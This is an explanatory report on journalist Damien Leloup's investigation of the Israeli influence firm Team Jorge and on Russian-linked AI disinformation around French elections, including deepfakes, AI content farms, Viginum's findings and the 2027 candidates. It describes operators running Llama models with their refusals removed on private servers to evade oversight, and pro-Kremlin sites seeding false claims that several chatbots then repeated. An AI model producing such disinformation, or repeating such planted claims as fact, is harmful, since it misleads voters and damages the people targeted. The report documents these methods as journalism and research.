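# Damien Leloup's reporting on AI-driven disinformation, deepfakes and election manipulation

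## Damien Leloup and the Team Jorge investigation

Damien Leloup is a French journalist who covers spyware, the conduct of technology companies and disinformation on social networks for the daily newspaper Le Monde. Much of this work has come out of international consortia, in which newsrooms in several countries pool leaked or secretly gathered material and publish together. His author page at Internazionale, an Italian magazine that has translated some of his articles, lists two he wrote with his colleague Martin Untersinger, one from July 2021 on the Pegasus spyware and one from July 2026 on the Moroccan security services. In July 2022 he appeared on a podcast of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, or ICIJ, to discuss the Uber Files, a leak of more than 120,000 company records, and what it revealed about Emmanuel Macron's undisclosed dealings with Uber as economy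 minister.

In his reporting on disinformation, Leloup is most closely associated with the investigation of Team Jorge, an Israeli group that sold election manipulation to clients. Two public documents describe his role. The consortium's main article, by Cécile Andrzejewski, lists Leloup and his Le Monde colleague Florian Reynaud among its contributors, and the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 14 March 2023 records both men's testimony under oath.

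Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, often through false accounts, sites or documents. It can use true information as well as false. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Team Jorge ran influence operations, and by 2022 it had added a text generator to its tools. The reporters who attended its sales pitch did not describe any deepfakes.

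### The undercover meetings

The investigation was part of a larger project, "Story Killers", which was prompted by the work of Gauri Lankesh, an Indian journalist murdered in September 2017, just before she was due to publish an editorial on her country's "lie-factories". Five years later, Forbidden Stories, a non-profit that continues the work of murdered, jailed or threatened reporters, took up her subject. According to its article *Story Killers* (2023), which opened the series on 14 February, more than 100 journalists from 30 outlets worked on the project for over six months. They investigated several firms that sell disinformation or something close to it. The article on Team Jorge was published a day later.

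Team Jorge is not a legal entity, and the journalists named it after the alias of the man who ran it. They linked him to Cambridge Analytica, the British company that acquired the personal data of nearly 87 million Facebook users to influence voters. Andrzejewski (2023) recounts in *Team Jorge* that the company's chief, Alexander Nix, asked for the surname of "Jorge" in an internal email in May 2015. A colleague replied the next day that Tal Hanan headed a firm called Demoman International.

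Frédéric Métézeau of Radio France and two Israeli reporters, Gur Megiddo of TheMarker and Omer Benjakob of Haaretz, posed as consultants to meet Hanan. Their invented client was an African leader who wanted to postpone or even cancel an election. They had to go through a series of intermediaries, including former intelligence officers, before they reached Hanan. Between July and December 2022, the reporters met him three times online and once at his office in Modi'in, Israel, and recorded every meeting.

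Métézeau told the parliamentary inquiry that he and his colleagues had weighed whether to go undercover and decided that the public's right to know justified it, since people in the disinformation trade work discreetly, sometimes anonymously or under a pseudonym. Going undercover got them live demonstrations that no interview would have produced. It also means that a good part of the evidence is a sales pitch by a man who had strong reason to exaggerate to win a paying customer.

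### What Hanan offered

Hanan described his business as "mainly intelligence and influence". He would first build a story that served the client, then push it through several channels at once.

The main channel was a platform Hanan called Advanced Impact Media Solutions (AIMS), which operators use to create and control false online identities, or avatars. He had offered Cambridge Analytica an early version in 2017. By 2022 his catalogue held more than 30,000 avatars, with accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Amazon and profile pictures that seem to have been other people's. Hanan told the reporters that one avatar, a blonde woman named Shannon Aiken, had ordered sex toys to the home of a client's political rival so that the rival's wife would suspect an affair. No one outside the firm appears to have confirmed that story.

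The latest version of AIMS could also write posts, comments or articles in any language after an operator typed in keywords and chose a positive, negative or neutral tone. For the demonstration, Hanan entered "Chad", "president", "brother" and "Déby" and asked for ten negative tweets about the Chadian government, which arrived twelve seconds later. The English was poor. One tweet complained of the rule of "President Brother Déby", treating the third keyword as part of his title. One of Hanan's associates said the appeal was volume, since a single operator could handle 300 profiles.

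That demonstration is the only published evidence of automatic writing at Team Jorge. Leloup mentioned the tool at the hearing, based on what his colleagues had seen. Neither he nor Andrzejewski tied it to any campaign, and several of the campaigns the consortium traced date from 2020 and 2021, before anyone had seen the generator work. The tool seems to have been a late addition to a business that already functioned without it.

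Hacking was the most alarming part of the pitch. In front of the reporters, Hanan opened two Gmail accounts, a Google Drive, an address book and several Telegram accounts belonging to senior African officials. He then sent messages from the Telegram accounts to the victims' contacts. Anyone with this access can read a campaign's plans and impersonate a politician to people who trust him.

Hanan also claimed that he could place stories in real news media, and he played a clip from the French 24-hour news channel BFMTV to prove it. He asked for about 6 million euros for one campaign. In 2015, he had sent Cambridge Analytica a brochure that quoted $160,000 for eight weeks of research and preparation, plus $40,000 in travel expenses. Andrzejewski calls the older rate much lower, but it covered only a preparatory phase, while the 6 million euros was for an entire campaign.

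### Checking the claims

Hanan liked to claim "33 presidential campaigns, 27 of which were successful". He gave no details about his clients, and Andrzejewski describes the claim as difficult to verify. Even a complete list of winners would be weak evidence that he had swayed the elections, because some candidates who hire a manipulator would have won anyway. He also claimed to have about 100 employees, which is impossible to confirm. He said that he did not interfere in Israel, Russia or national politics in the United States, but Sandrine Rigaud, editor-in-chief of Forbidden Stories, warned the inquiry that nobody had checked this independently. Some of the technology in his presentation may not have been his. He showed products of TA9, an Israeli surveillance company, after erasing its logo, and TA9 said that it had never done business with him.

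The evidence for the hacking is stronger because Hanan made a mistake. After sending messages from a victim's Telegram account, he deleted them on his side but forgot to delete them for the recipient. The consortium found one recipient who still had the messages, which confirmed that Hanan had accessed the accounts of people close to William Ruto in the summer of 2022, shortly before Ruto won Kenya's presidential election. However, Andrzejewski writes that there is no definitive proof that Team Jorge was behind attempts to manipulate the election.

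The reporters set a trap to identify Hanan's avatars. They asked him to make the hashtag #RIP_Emmanuel trend, which would spread a false rumour that an emu who had become an internet celebrity that summer had died. Hanan's accounts posted messages mourning the emu. Those accounts, and others that Hanan had shown as examples, gave Leloup and Reynaud leads to investigate.

In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 15* (2023), Reynaud tells the inquiry that he and Leloup next searched for groups of accounts that shared the same links within a short time and whose activity seemed automated, instead of judging whether each profile looked fake. The large platforms call this pattern coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Métézeau had described the profiles as undetectable, and individually they may well have been, but their coordinated activity exposed them.

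The two journalists identified about 2,000 of the 40,000 avatars that Team Jorge by then claimed to have, and Leloup told the deputies that they could have missed whole parts of a campaign. They still uncovered some twenty campaigns. In 2021 the avatars attacked the British health agency that was investigating a laboratory over some 43,000 false negative Covid tests. In 2020 they defended Tomás Zerón, a former Mexican official who faces charges of kidnapping and torture in connection with the investigation into 43 missing students. The laboratory's owner denied any link with "Jorge", and Zerón's lawyer said that his client was not responsible for any campaign on his behalf. The consortium often could not tell who had paid for a campaign.

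Leloup said that only some of the twenty campaigns had a political element, and that those were mostly in Latin America and Africa. Métézeau added that the firm had not boasted of working on any French election and that nothing in the journalists' material suggested it had. The best-documented part of Team Jorge's activity therefore looks rather different from its advertising. The avatars and break-ins were real, but many of the traceable campaigns served private disputes. Hanan denied "any wrong doing". Métézeau said that a month after publication, the Israeli police and courts had taken no action against Hanan.

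### The BFMTV broadcasts

The clip Hanan played to the reporters came from a midnight bulletin in December 2022. Rachid M'Barki, one of the channel's best-known presenters, read a short item on new European sanctions against Russia and said they made yacht builders in Monaco "fear the worst".

Métézeau first wondered whether a general news channel would run such an item. In January 2023 the consortium sent this and similar clips to BFMTV and asked whether they were genuine. The channel replied that it had broadcast them and that they did not fit its editorial line. It suspended M'Barki and began an internal inquiry. M'Barki cited his "editorial free will" and said that the items had come from Jean-Pierre Duthion, a lobbyist. He denied taking money. "Maybe I was tricked," he said, adding that he had not felt he was taking part in an operation. Duthion confirmed to Forbidden Stories that he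 had worked on the subject of the Monaco yachts. He would not name his client and said that such orders pass through intermediaries who do not know the final client.

Few people watch the news at midnight, but the clips didn't need a large live audience. Métézeau told the inquiry that once someone had cut out a clip and posted it, it circulated with the credibility of information from a major French channel. Team Jorge's avatars spread some of the clips this way, and the firm could then show them to the next customer as proof of its reach.

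Leloup suspected that a private actor was behind the campaign around the clip. By his account, the campaign disparaged certain companies in the yachting business, a British one in particular, and spread the message that seizing Russian oligarchs' yachts hit the wrong people and would destroy jobs. None of the methods he described required generative AI. Besides the BFMTV item, the campaign used bogus articles that media outlets had published for a fee. It also staged two demonstrations, in London and Monaco, where actors protested or handed out leaflets for a few minutes, just long enough to be filmed.

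BFMTV dismissed M'Barki in February 2023 and filed a complaint against persons unknown for passive corruption (taking bribes) and breach of trust. Satellifacts' *BFM TV / Interference* (2023) reported on 23 March that a preliminary investigation was open in Paris. M'Barki had appeared before the parliamentary inquiry on 22 March and again denied that there was ever any question of payment, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 17* (2023). Duthion testified behind closed doors on 12 April and said that he had never paid a journalist, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2023).

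Both men later changed their accounts. *Story Killers* (Andrzejewski and Peruchon, 2024) reports that M'Barki admitted to the Paris financial police in December 2023 that he had received money, and acknowledged "actions of passive bribery". The sum was 6,000 to 8,000 euros in cash, over five or six occasions. Investigators found messages on Duthion's phone in which M'Barki sent photographs of his teleprompter and sometimes changed the text at the lobbyist's request just before going on air. On 8 December 2023 a judge placed M'Barki under formal investigation for passive corruption and breach of trust. In French procedure, this stage comes before any decision on a trial. Duthion, under formal investigation since October, admitted to a judge on 12 January 2024 that he had bribed M'Barki.

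By then the inquiry had spread beyond the Monaco yachts to suspected payments linked to Qatar. It was still running on 26 October 2026, when La Lettre's *Ingérences étrangères* reported that a second investigating judge, Nicolas Baietto, had joined Serge Tournaire on the case, and that a lobbyist, a member of parliament and a journalist were under formal investigation.

The admissions establish that Duthion paid M'Barki, but not that Team Jorge ordered the broadcasts. The evidence that it did consists of Hanan's own boast, the avatars that spread the clips, and some fake news sites that carried both the clips and editorials under Duthion's name. Métézeau told the deputies it was not yet known whether another intermediary stood between Team Jorge and Duthion.

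### Leloup before the National Assembly

On 14 March 2023, Leloup appeared before an inquiry into foreign interference by the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, along with Reynaud, Métézeau, Rigaud and Maxime Tellier of Radio France. He began by describing the firm's technical skill. He said it had found fairly elaborate ways around the large social networks' defences and kept changing its platform, but that some of its campaigns had little or no effect.

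Leloup was most surprised by the clients, who included companies, businessmen and people in trouble with the courts in their own countries. People usually think of disinformation, he said, as something that states and their intelligence services do to one another. Le Monde had written of an "uberisation" of these techniques, and the committee's chairman, Jean-Philippe Tanguy, asked what the word meant. Leloup answered that tools once reserved for seven or eight large intelligence services were now within reach of a millionaire who wanted revenge on somebody. He had avoided the word "democratisation" because it seemed to him out of place.

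The journalists disagreed in front of the deputies about what to do. Métézeau compared a false profile to a forged passport and wanted to reopen the question of anonymity online. Leloup said their positions were radically opposed. He conceded that this might sound odd from someone who had just spent months unmasking accounts, but he considered anonymity a fundamental freedom, and said that in some countries it was what allowed journalists to work at all. He wanted to punish conduct instead, leaving alone people who use a pseudonym but obey the law and a platform's rules, and sanctioning anyone who runs 500 false accounts together to spread false information. His own work with Reynaud had shown that looking at conduct can expose an operation without anyone having to rule on whether each post is true, though Leloup granted that it does not catch everything. He also complained that the platforms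 alone decide which campaigns to make public, and said he believed Facebook was withholding a good deal of interesting information.

Leloup expected little from technical defences because attackers usually stay ahead of them, but he thought exposure might deter them. American agencies now name the people behind an attack and publish the charges even when they have no hope of an arrest, and he thought this hampered the culprits more than its symbolic appearance suggests. He contrasted this with France, where hackers targeted Macron's presidential campaign in the 2017 Macron Leaks. Leloup considered this probably the gravest attempt at interference in French democracy since the Second World War. The public had still heard nothing of what the investigators found, and he told the deputies that such operations would continue as long as the state kept silent.

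## How AI-made fakes are produced and spread around elections

When Leloup complained of official silence in 2023, France already had a service, Viginum, for detecting foreign manipulation online. The government created it in 2021 and attached it to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which answers to the prime minister. Much of what the public now knows about Russian operations around French elections comes from Viginum, and most of the rest from research groups, security companies and journalists.

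Viginum assesses whether an operation counts as "foreign digital interference", not whether it uses AI. The term has four conditions, and VIGINUM's *Matriochka* (2024) has a chapter on each. The content must be clearly inaccurate or misleading; its spread must be artificial or automated, massive and deliberate; a foreign actor must be directly or indirectly involved; and the operation must threaten the fundamental interests of the nation. A clumsy photomontage that foreign operators push through false accounts can therefore qualify, while a flawless deepfake that a French voter posts under their own name would not. Open foreign propaganda also falls outside the definition. In *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, Pédech (2026) interviewed Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, who put the American MAGA movement in that category because it is powerful enough to need no disguise.

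Three names recur in the French cases. Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that plants invented scandals, often with staged or AI-made videos. CopyCop is a Russian-linked network of false news sites that publishes AI-rewritten articles. Matryoshka ("Matriochka" in French) is a pro-Russian operation that spreads fakes styled as reports by real news outlets. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one network, whereas Viginum treats CopyCop as a separate operation that works closely with Storm-1516.

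Storm-1516's campaigns are also hard to count. In May 2025 the French Foreign Ministry counted 77 since 2023, against France, Ukraine and other Western countries (*France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries*, 2025). A year later Dhiver told deputies that Storm-1516 had carried out more than 200 actions against French interests alone in two years, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026). The two figures probably cover different things, so comparing them is a poor way to judge how fast the operation grew.

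### Inventing a scandal and its evidence

In the summer of 2024, operators used a French-language site called Vérité Cachée ("hidden truth", veritecachee.fr) to publish a story that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a new Bugatti. As evidence, they offered a video of a supposed dealership employee and an invoice for 4.5 million euros. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Russian disinformation networks ramp up attacks on European elections* (2024), the video was a deepfake and the invoice a forgery. The operators had set up the site less than two weeks after Emmanuel Macron called a snap parliamentary election, but this story was unrelated to the vote. It hinted at corruption in Kyiv, which served Russia's wider aim of weakening support for Ukraine.

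AI replaced only the performer here. Storm-1516 has often hired amateurs for this role, and they appeared on screen or lent their voices in an estimated majority of the 77 campaigns. Most of them read out a text, and many of those in the French and English videos had a strong Eastern European accent. Real performers can also be identified. Fact-checkers found that one, who had posed as an employee of the Cartier shop in New York, was a student who had lived in Saint Petersburg. A synthetic speaker can be given any accent, and there is no performer for reporters to interview.

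People still had to choose Zelenska as the target, decide on a luxury car and prepare an invoice that matched the video. Darren Linvill, who studies the network at Clemson University, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it was highly organised. Investigators link the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American former police officer living in Moscow, but Linvill thought it unlikely that Dougan wrote the stories or made the videos. Dougan called himself a "simple web host" and denied knowing anything about the two French sites.

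Other fakes in the same campaign needed no AI. On 19 June 2024 somebody registered ensemble-24.fr, an address easily mistaken for ensemble-2024.fr, the real site of Macron's coalition. The copy promised a "Macron bonus" of 100 euros to anyone who voted for the coalition's candidates. DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) traces the candidates' portraits to official photographs, which still carried the French parliament's copyright data. The site's code also contained a Cyrillic "с" in place of a Latin "c", which points to someone with a Russian keyboard, though it would be weak evidence by itself.

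Forgers still used simple tools in 2025. On another CopyCop site, they published a screenshot of an invented WhatsApp group called "Chat du Tribunal de Paris" to support a claim that the government was about to have Marine Le Pen and other right-wing politicians arrested.

### Filling the false news site

A site with only one sensational article would look suspicious, so operators surround the article with ordinary news, which they produce mostly with AI. The result is an AI content farm, a group of websites filled largely with articles that AI has written or rewritten.

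Researchers at DFRLab could see how this worked because the operators were careless. The researchers downloaded all 5,486 articles from France en Colère ("angry France"), the site that had promoted the false bonus. Most came from an older disinformation site that had since gone offline. More than 200 still contained a French instruction to a language model to rewrite the article from a conservative position hostile to Macron's policies and favourable to working-class citizens. In some, the rewriting had failed, and the operators had published the stolen article unchanged with the instruction attached.

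These mistakes reveal only part of the AI use. DFRLab found the instruction in 14 of the 52 articles that cited well-known French newspapers, while the other 38 seemed to have gone through the model successfully. Many of the originals were behind a paywall, so the operators may have paid for subscriptions to the newspapers they were copying.

CopyCop then grew quickly. Between February and June 2025, its operators registered at least 141 sites posing as French news outlets, by Recorded Future's count, using at least 43 throwaway email addresses. By September, the network had added more than 300 sites that year, including those aimed at other countries.

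CopyCop's operators probably wrote the articles with a version of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released for anyone to download. Other developers had removed its tendency to refuse certain requests. The operators seem to have run the model on their own servers, where no AI company could read their requests or close their account. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, financed those servers.

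The evidence that CopyCop used Llama is good but circumstantial. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of it. In a later interview with French media, a script on his screen used Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. One CopyCop article also contained a stray chatbot message giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The Llama version that Recorded Future considers the closest match has a cutoff of March 2023, but models often get their own cutoff wrong. Recorded Future named two likely candidates, both small models with about 8 billion parameters. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which may explain why the sites kept publishing chatbot messages, including a request for more context from the operator.

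At this stage, AI mainly supplied the background articles, and small, unreliable models were enough because few people needed to read them. Recorded Future distinguishes this bulk text from "targeted" content, such as deepfakes, dossiers and interviews with fake whistleblowers. It thinks the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, probably prepares most of the targeted material, and Dougan some of it. A site may publish only rewritten news for months until the operators need it for a scandal. Recorded Future (2024) had already judged that humans probably wrote the targeted articles on the newer French sites, and had seen almost nobody share the AI-written ones.

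### Getting the story seen

Operators next need someone to post the story where people will see it. In 45 of Storm-1516's 77 campaigns, the first post came from a throwaway account, often in the name of an invented whistleblower. Since March 2024, they have increasingly used the established accounts of pro-Russian influencers instead, apparently for payment, which gives them an immediate audience.

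The false bonus story followed a similar route. A pro-Kremlin outlet on Telegram seems to have posted it first, other channels repeated it in what looked like machine-translated English, German and Spanish, and a pro-Russian French influencer shared it on X. At least six sites in Portal Kombat, another Russian-linked network, then published it, citing the Telegram channels as their source. The Bugatti story spread further. Russian state media and a Jordanian news outlet reported it, and MSN, one of the world's most visited news sites, republished the Jordanian article. Translation was the only step on this route where the use of AI was evident.

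Matryoshka sends its fakes directly to journalists. VIGINUM described the routine in June 2024, after following at least 90 rounds of it. Two or three accounts post a fake on X within minutes of each other. Thirty to 45 minutes later, another two or three accounts start sharing it in replies to newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking them to verify it. They send a reply about every 45 seconds for several hours, and each round reaches 50 to 150 targets.

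Viginum concluded that people were probably running the Matryoshka accounts by hand in 2024, even though that pace looks automated. The operators made mistakes that software would be unlikely to make. One account posted another's text, and an account called "lobs" received a message probably meant for the magazine Le Nouvel Obs. For the first few months, most of the accounts seemed to come from a company that sells them. The fake news reports apparently consisted of stock footage and royalty-free music under a stolen logo.

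Other suppliers offer more automation. Dhiver described companies that sell batches of SIM cards for verifying accounts created in bulk, and software to control those accounts from one place. Team Jorge's avatar platform was a similar product. Some firms will run an entire operation for a client. Around the municipal elections of March 2026, Viginum found a network of websites and false accounts that attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise and several of its candidates. It traced the network to Israel through Hebrew characters in the sites' metadata and the location of some accounts, and saw possible similarities with the work of the Israeli company Blackcore. Like Leloup and his colleagues three years earlier, Viginum could not identify the client.

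### The false France-Soir article

On Wednesday 4 February 2026, an article on france-soir.net, a site imitating the French online daily France-Soir, linked Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The article carried the name and photograph of Victor Cousin, a reporter at the newspaper Le Parisien. Cousin learned of it at 1.22 the next morning from NewsGuard, an American company that tracks disinformation, according to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026).

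The operators also used a video made to look like a news report. An account that Viginum called a frequent relay for Storm-1516 was the first to share it on X, and many other accounts that Viginum was already watching then passed it on. According to FOX 41 Yakima's *France detects Russia-linked Epstein smear attempt against Macron*, Viginum linked the website to CopyCop "with a high degree of confidence" but said only that Storm-1516 had likely conducted the operation. Dougan connects the two, since Viginum says he maintains part of Storm-1516's infrastructure.

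The real France-Soir complained, and the fake site presented as the story's source was offline by the end of 5 February. French Response, an X account that the foreign ministry uses to rebut false claims, had also called the story false. However, Reuters' *Pro-Russia disinformation falsely links Macron to Epstein, French government source says* (2026) found that the video was still available on X. X did not answer when Reuters asked whether the French authorities had requested the video's removal.

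AI may have helped produce the video or the text, but the operation did not depend on it. The operation got its credibility by stealing a newspaper's brand and a real reporter's name.

### The candidates for 2027

By the municipal elections, France had set up a network of election and security bodies to share information on interference. Viginum identified four operations during the campaign. One was the operation it traced to Israel. Another, previously unknown, used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 French-language websites to spread divisive content. Storm-1516 copied the campaign site of Paris mayoral candidate Pierre-Yves Bournazel to misrepresent his programme, and Matryoshka imitated several news outlets, including Leloup's newspaper, Le Monde.

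On 24 July 2026, a French security source told AFP that the network Storm-1516 had spent a week spreading false claims about the health of Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister running in the April 2027 presidential election. The source called it the first such campaign against a declared candidate. Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) points out that the source did not explain how investigators had identified the network.

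The operation against Raphaël Glucksmann, a centre-left member of the European Parliament who had not yet declared his candidacy, is the clearest AI case of the three. Operators built a fake version of the news outlet Blast and published an article accusing his partner, the journalist Léa Salamé, of trying to buy favourable coverage. An accompanying video used a faked version of the voice of Edwy Plenel, another well-known journalist. Plenel publicly confirmed that the material was false. A security source attributed the operation to Storm-1516, according to 24matins' *Glucksmann dénonce une manœuvre russe autour de la campagne 2027* (2026). Glucksmann said the SGDSN had told him that the operation was also linked to the GRU.

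Gabriel Attal, also a former prime minister, was targeted with a different method. Researchers found eight videos imitating outlets including BFM, Le Figaro and Le Monde. One falsely claimed that his father had died of a cocaine overdose, and another that Attal had Parkinson's disease. The videos mixed these inventions with verifiable facts, such as the year of his father's death. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider attributed them to Matryoshka, relying on a research project called Bot Blocker. Viginum also blamed Russia for an operation against Attal, according to RTL's *Cette campagne va être d'une violence et d'un niveau de manipulation inouïs* (2026). On 21 August it reported new operations, according to La Gazette France's *Présidentielle* (2026).

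All three attributions are plausible, since the methods match earlier cases and all three men support Ukraine. But they are harder for an outsider to check than the attribution in the France-Soir case, where Viginum named the site and the first account and said how confident it was.

Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry into the Glucksmann case on 6 August and gave it to the police cybercrime brigade, according to Loupia's *Après un deepfake visant Raphaël Glucksmann, le parquet ouvre une enquête* (2026). By 18 August they had also taken up the other two cases. LCP's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026) reports that they acted on their own initiative in all three, before receiving any complaint. Attal filed a complaint on 7 August, and Glucksmann announced his on 12 August.

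### What platforms and the state can do

Viginum can expose an operation, but Dhiver told Pédech that neither her service nor the election network can order a removal. Viginum sends the platforms technical details and lists of false accounts that break their terms of use, and the platforms decide whether to suspend the accounts. Dhiver called this cooperation particularly effective during the municipal elections. But earlier, by spring 2025, the platforms had suspended few of the dozens of Storm-1516 accounts that journalists had exposed.

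The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections. The law's first major test came in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner of the first round. The European Commission opened proceedings that month over whether TikTok had done enough to limit such risks. The alleged campaign relied on paid influencers and coordinated accounts rather than deepfakes, so a rule aimed only at AI-made content would not have covered most of it.

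The French government's strategy and planning office considers the EU's framework still too slow in a crisis, and describes Viginum as essential but purely reactive (HCSP, 2026). An election fake can mislead voters within a day or two, while a formal investigation of a platform takes months or years.

The platforms' own payments add to the problem. In December 2025 a young man in Burkina Faso used AI to make a video of a coup in France and posted it on Facebook and TikTok, where it drew millions of views. Dhiver told the deputies that the man was advertising his skill at making convincing AI videos. AI let one person with no intelligence service behind him do what Storm-1516 does with scriptwriters and actors. Viginum says that such profit-driven operations are multiplying, and that they often meet all the conditions for foreign digital interference even when the people behind them have no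 political aim. These people can earn money from advertising, from the platforms' payments to creators, or by building up accounts to sell.

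## How far generative AI changes disinformation

Outside his Le Monde articles, Leloup's only traceable comment on AI in disinformation came at the 2023 hearing, where he briefly mentioned Team Jorge's text generator but did not say how much difference he thought it made. He said more about whether disinformation works. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he said that in many cases Team Jorge's false accounts talked to one another without catching the public's interest. But he warned that a campaign could do considerable damage if it used forged documents or an elaborate plan to destroy someone's reputation.

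Those remarks predate nearly all the AI-made fakes in the French cases. Since then, generative AI could have made disinformation cheaper to produce, more realistic, more widely seen or better at changing votes. The evidence is good for cheaper production, weaker for realism, weaker still for reach and weakest for changing votes.

### Cheaper production

François Bayrou, then prime minister, told a Viginum forum on 28 March 2025 that AI allowed manipulation "on an unprecedented scale" (quoted in Huet, Sadeghi and Labbe, *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, NewsGuard). He was probably right, at least about written text.

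The best measurement of AI's effect comes from DCWeekly, an English-language site linked to Dougan, which began using generative AI in 2023. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues including Darren Linvill, compares the site's articles from before and after the change. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. However, the researchers gave participants the articles to read, whereas almost nobody shared the AI-written articles on CopyCop's sites.

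The saving on deepfakes is less clear. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, collected by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar material would have cost without AI, and concluded that an editor or a voice actor could have made it for a modest sum.

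The sample contained only cases that journalists had noticed, and the price of one video is a poor guide to what hundreds would cost. Video generators have also improved since 2024. Still, the estimate suggests that AI most helps people with little money, who no longer need the means of Leloup's vengeful millionaire to make one convincing video. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a military intelligence agency, but it might have stopped the young man in Burkina Faso who invented a coup in France.

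### Greater realism

In early February 2025, someone posted a video on X in which a man calling himself Lionel Torres accused Brigitte Macron of sexually abusing him when he was 12 and she was his teacher. The real Torres, a 50-year-old civil servant living near Lyon, told NewsGuard that he had been her pupil but had never recorded the video or made the accusation.

The operators had apparently used face-swapping software to put his features on another person. The deepfake was poor because the lips did not match the words and the supposed Frenchman had a heavy Slavic accent. The true details were more convincing. The operators had found a real former pupil and added genuine yearbook pictures.

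They did something similar in a video uploaded to YouTube on 28 March, in which a supposed AIDS activist named Réaulf Fleming said his late brother Dimitri had had sex with Emmanuel Macron. Fleming and Dimitri are real people who posed for photographs with Macron on the Caribbean island of Saint-Martin in 2018, but they are cousins. The organisation Fleming supposedly worked for had never heard of him, and there is no evidence that he is the man in the video.

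VIGINUM describes Storm-1516's deepfakes and videos as "of varying quality". Today's software could correct flaws in the lips and accent, so viewers should not count on them for much longer. Better software makes a fake harder to spot by eye, but it does not make the story harder to check. Even if the video had been flawless, reporters could still have found Torres and asked him about it, and he could still have denied it.

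Forged documents, which Leloup singled out in 2023, often require no AI. *Can Russian Meddling Swing France's Presidential Election?* (Laborde, 2026) notes that the false story about Macron and Epstein in February 2026 came with doctored screenshots of supposed emails from the US Justice Department.

### Wider reach

Huet and colleagues found five Storm-1516 stories targeting France between December 2024 and March 2025, compared with one in the previous four months.

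| | August–November 2024 | December 2024–March 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1 | 5 | 5 times |
| Posts | 938 | 38,877 | 41 times |
| Posts per story | 938 | about 7,775 | 8.3 times |
| Views | 845,000 | 55.8 million | 66 times |
| Views per post | about 900 | about 1,435 | 1.6 times |

The 66-fold rise in views is the product of five times as many stories, 8.3 times as many posts per story, and 1.6 times as many views per post. Nearly all of the growth came from more stories and more posts about each one.

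Generative AI may explain some of the extra stories, because it makes each one quicker to produce. It may also have written some of the posts, though NewsGuard does not say how many, and influencers can share videos without it. AI content farms probably contributed little. NewsGuard noted at the time that France had so far avoided the networks of false local news sites that spread such stories in the United States (171 sites) and Germany (102 sites). CopyCop was only then registering most of its French sites.

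In those months, platforms were also cutting back moderation, and France was stepping up its support for Ukraine. A French military officer told NewsGuard that Storm-1516 is among the first groups to act whenever that support increases. The comparison also starts from a single story, so a more successful story in autumn 2024 would have made the increase look much smaller.

The 55.8 million views also do not represent 55.8 million people, because platforms generally record a view when a post appears on a screen. A user who sees the same video five times can add five views, and someone who scrolls past may count as much as someone who watches to the end. Automated accounts can inflate the number further. Even an accurate count of viewers would not show how many believed the story.

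Many of the viewers could not have voted in France. The posts were in 12 languages, including Albanian and Vietnamese, and only 1,284 of them, about 3%, came from accounts based in France. The French share of the views may have been higher, since people in France also see posts from abroad, but NewsGuard does not break down views by country. The Fleming story drew 14.6 million views, more than a quarter of the total.

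Operators can also pay to reach more people. Deschamps (2026) puts the false Epstein story at about 1.1 million views, helped by X accounts that were very probably paid (*La désinformation assistée par IA ?*). Storm-1516 now pays such accounts per click, a French official told The Economist. Its fakes can still flop, as did a video before the Paris municipal election claiming that Pierre-Yves Bournazel would turn the Centre Pompidou into a migrant shelter.

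People may also blame AI for attention that a subject attracted without it. After violence at French protests in autumn 2026, the authorities considered suspending TikTok, partly on the grounds that AI or foreign interference had amplified the unrest. *Violences sur TikTok* (2026), from the French economics institute CEPREMAP, tested that argument on nearly a million public videos with 16 billion views and found no major artificial amplification. The researchers could not see private messages or personalised recommendations, and they studied protests rather than an election, but they had far more material than anyone has assembled on Storm-1516.

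Chatbots give disinformation a route that did not exist before generative AI. In April 2025 NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots whether Fleming had said that his brother had an affair with Macron and died of AIDS. Five, including Le Chat from the French company Mistral, repeated the false claim as fact, and the other six debunked it. Some chatbots cited two West African news sites that had published the claim a day after the video appeared. By 1 April, the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, had picked it up as well.

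Dougan had described this strategy in Moscow that January, saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard's test suggests that his claim had some basis, but the question included the false story, and few voters would think to ask a chatbot about Réaulf Fleming. The test is also more than a year and a half old, and the chatbots have changed since.

### Effect on votes

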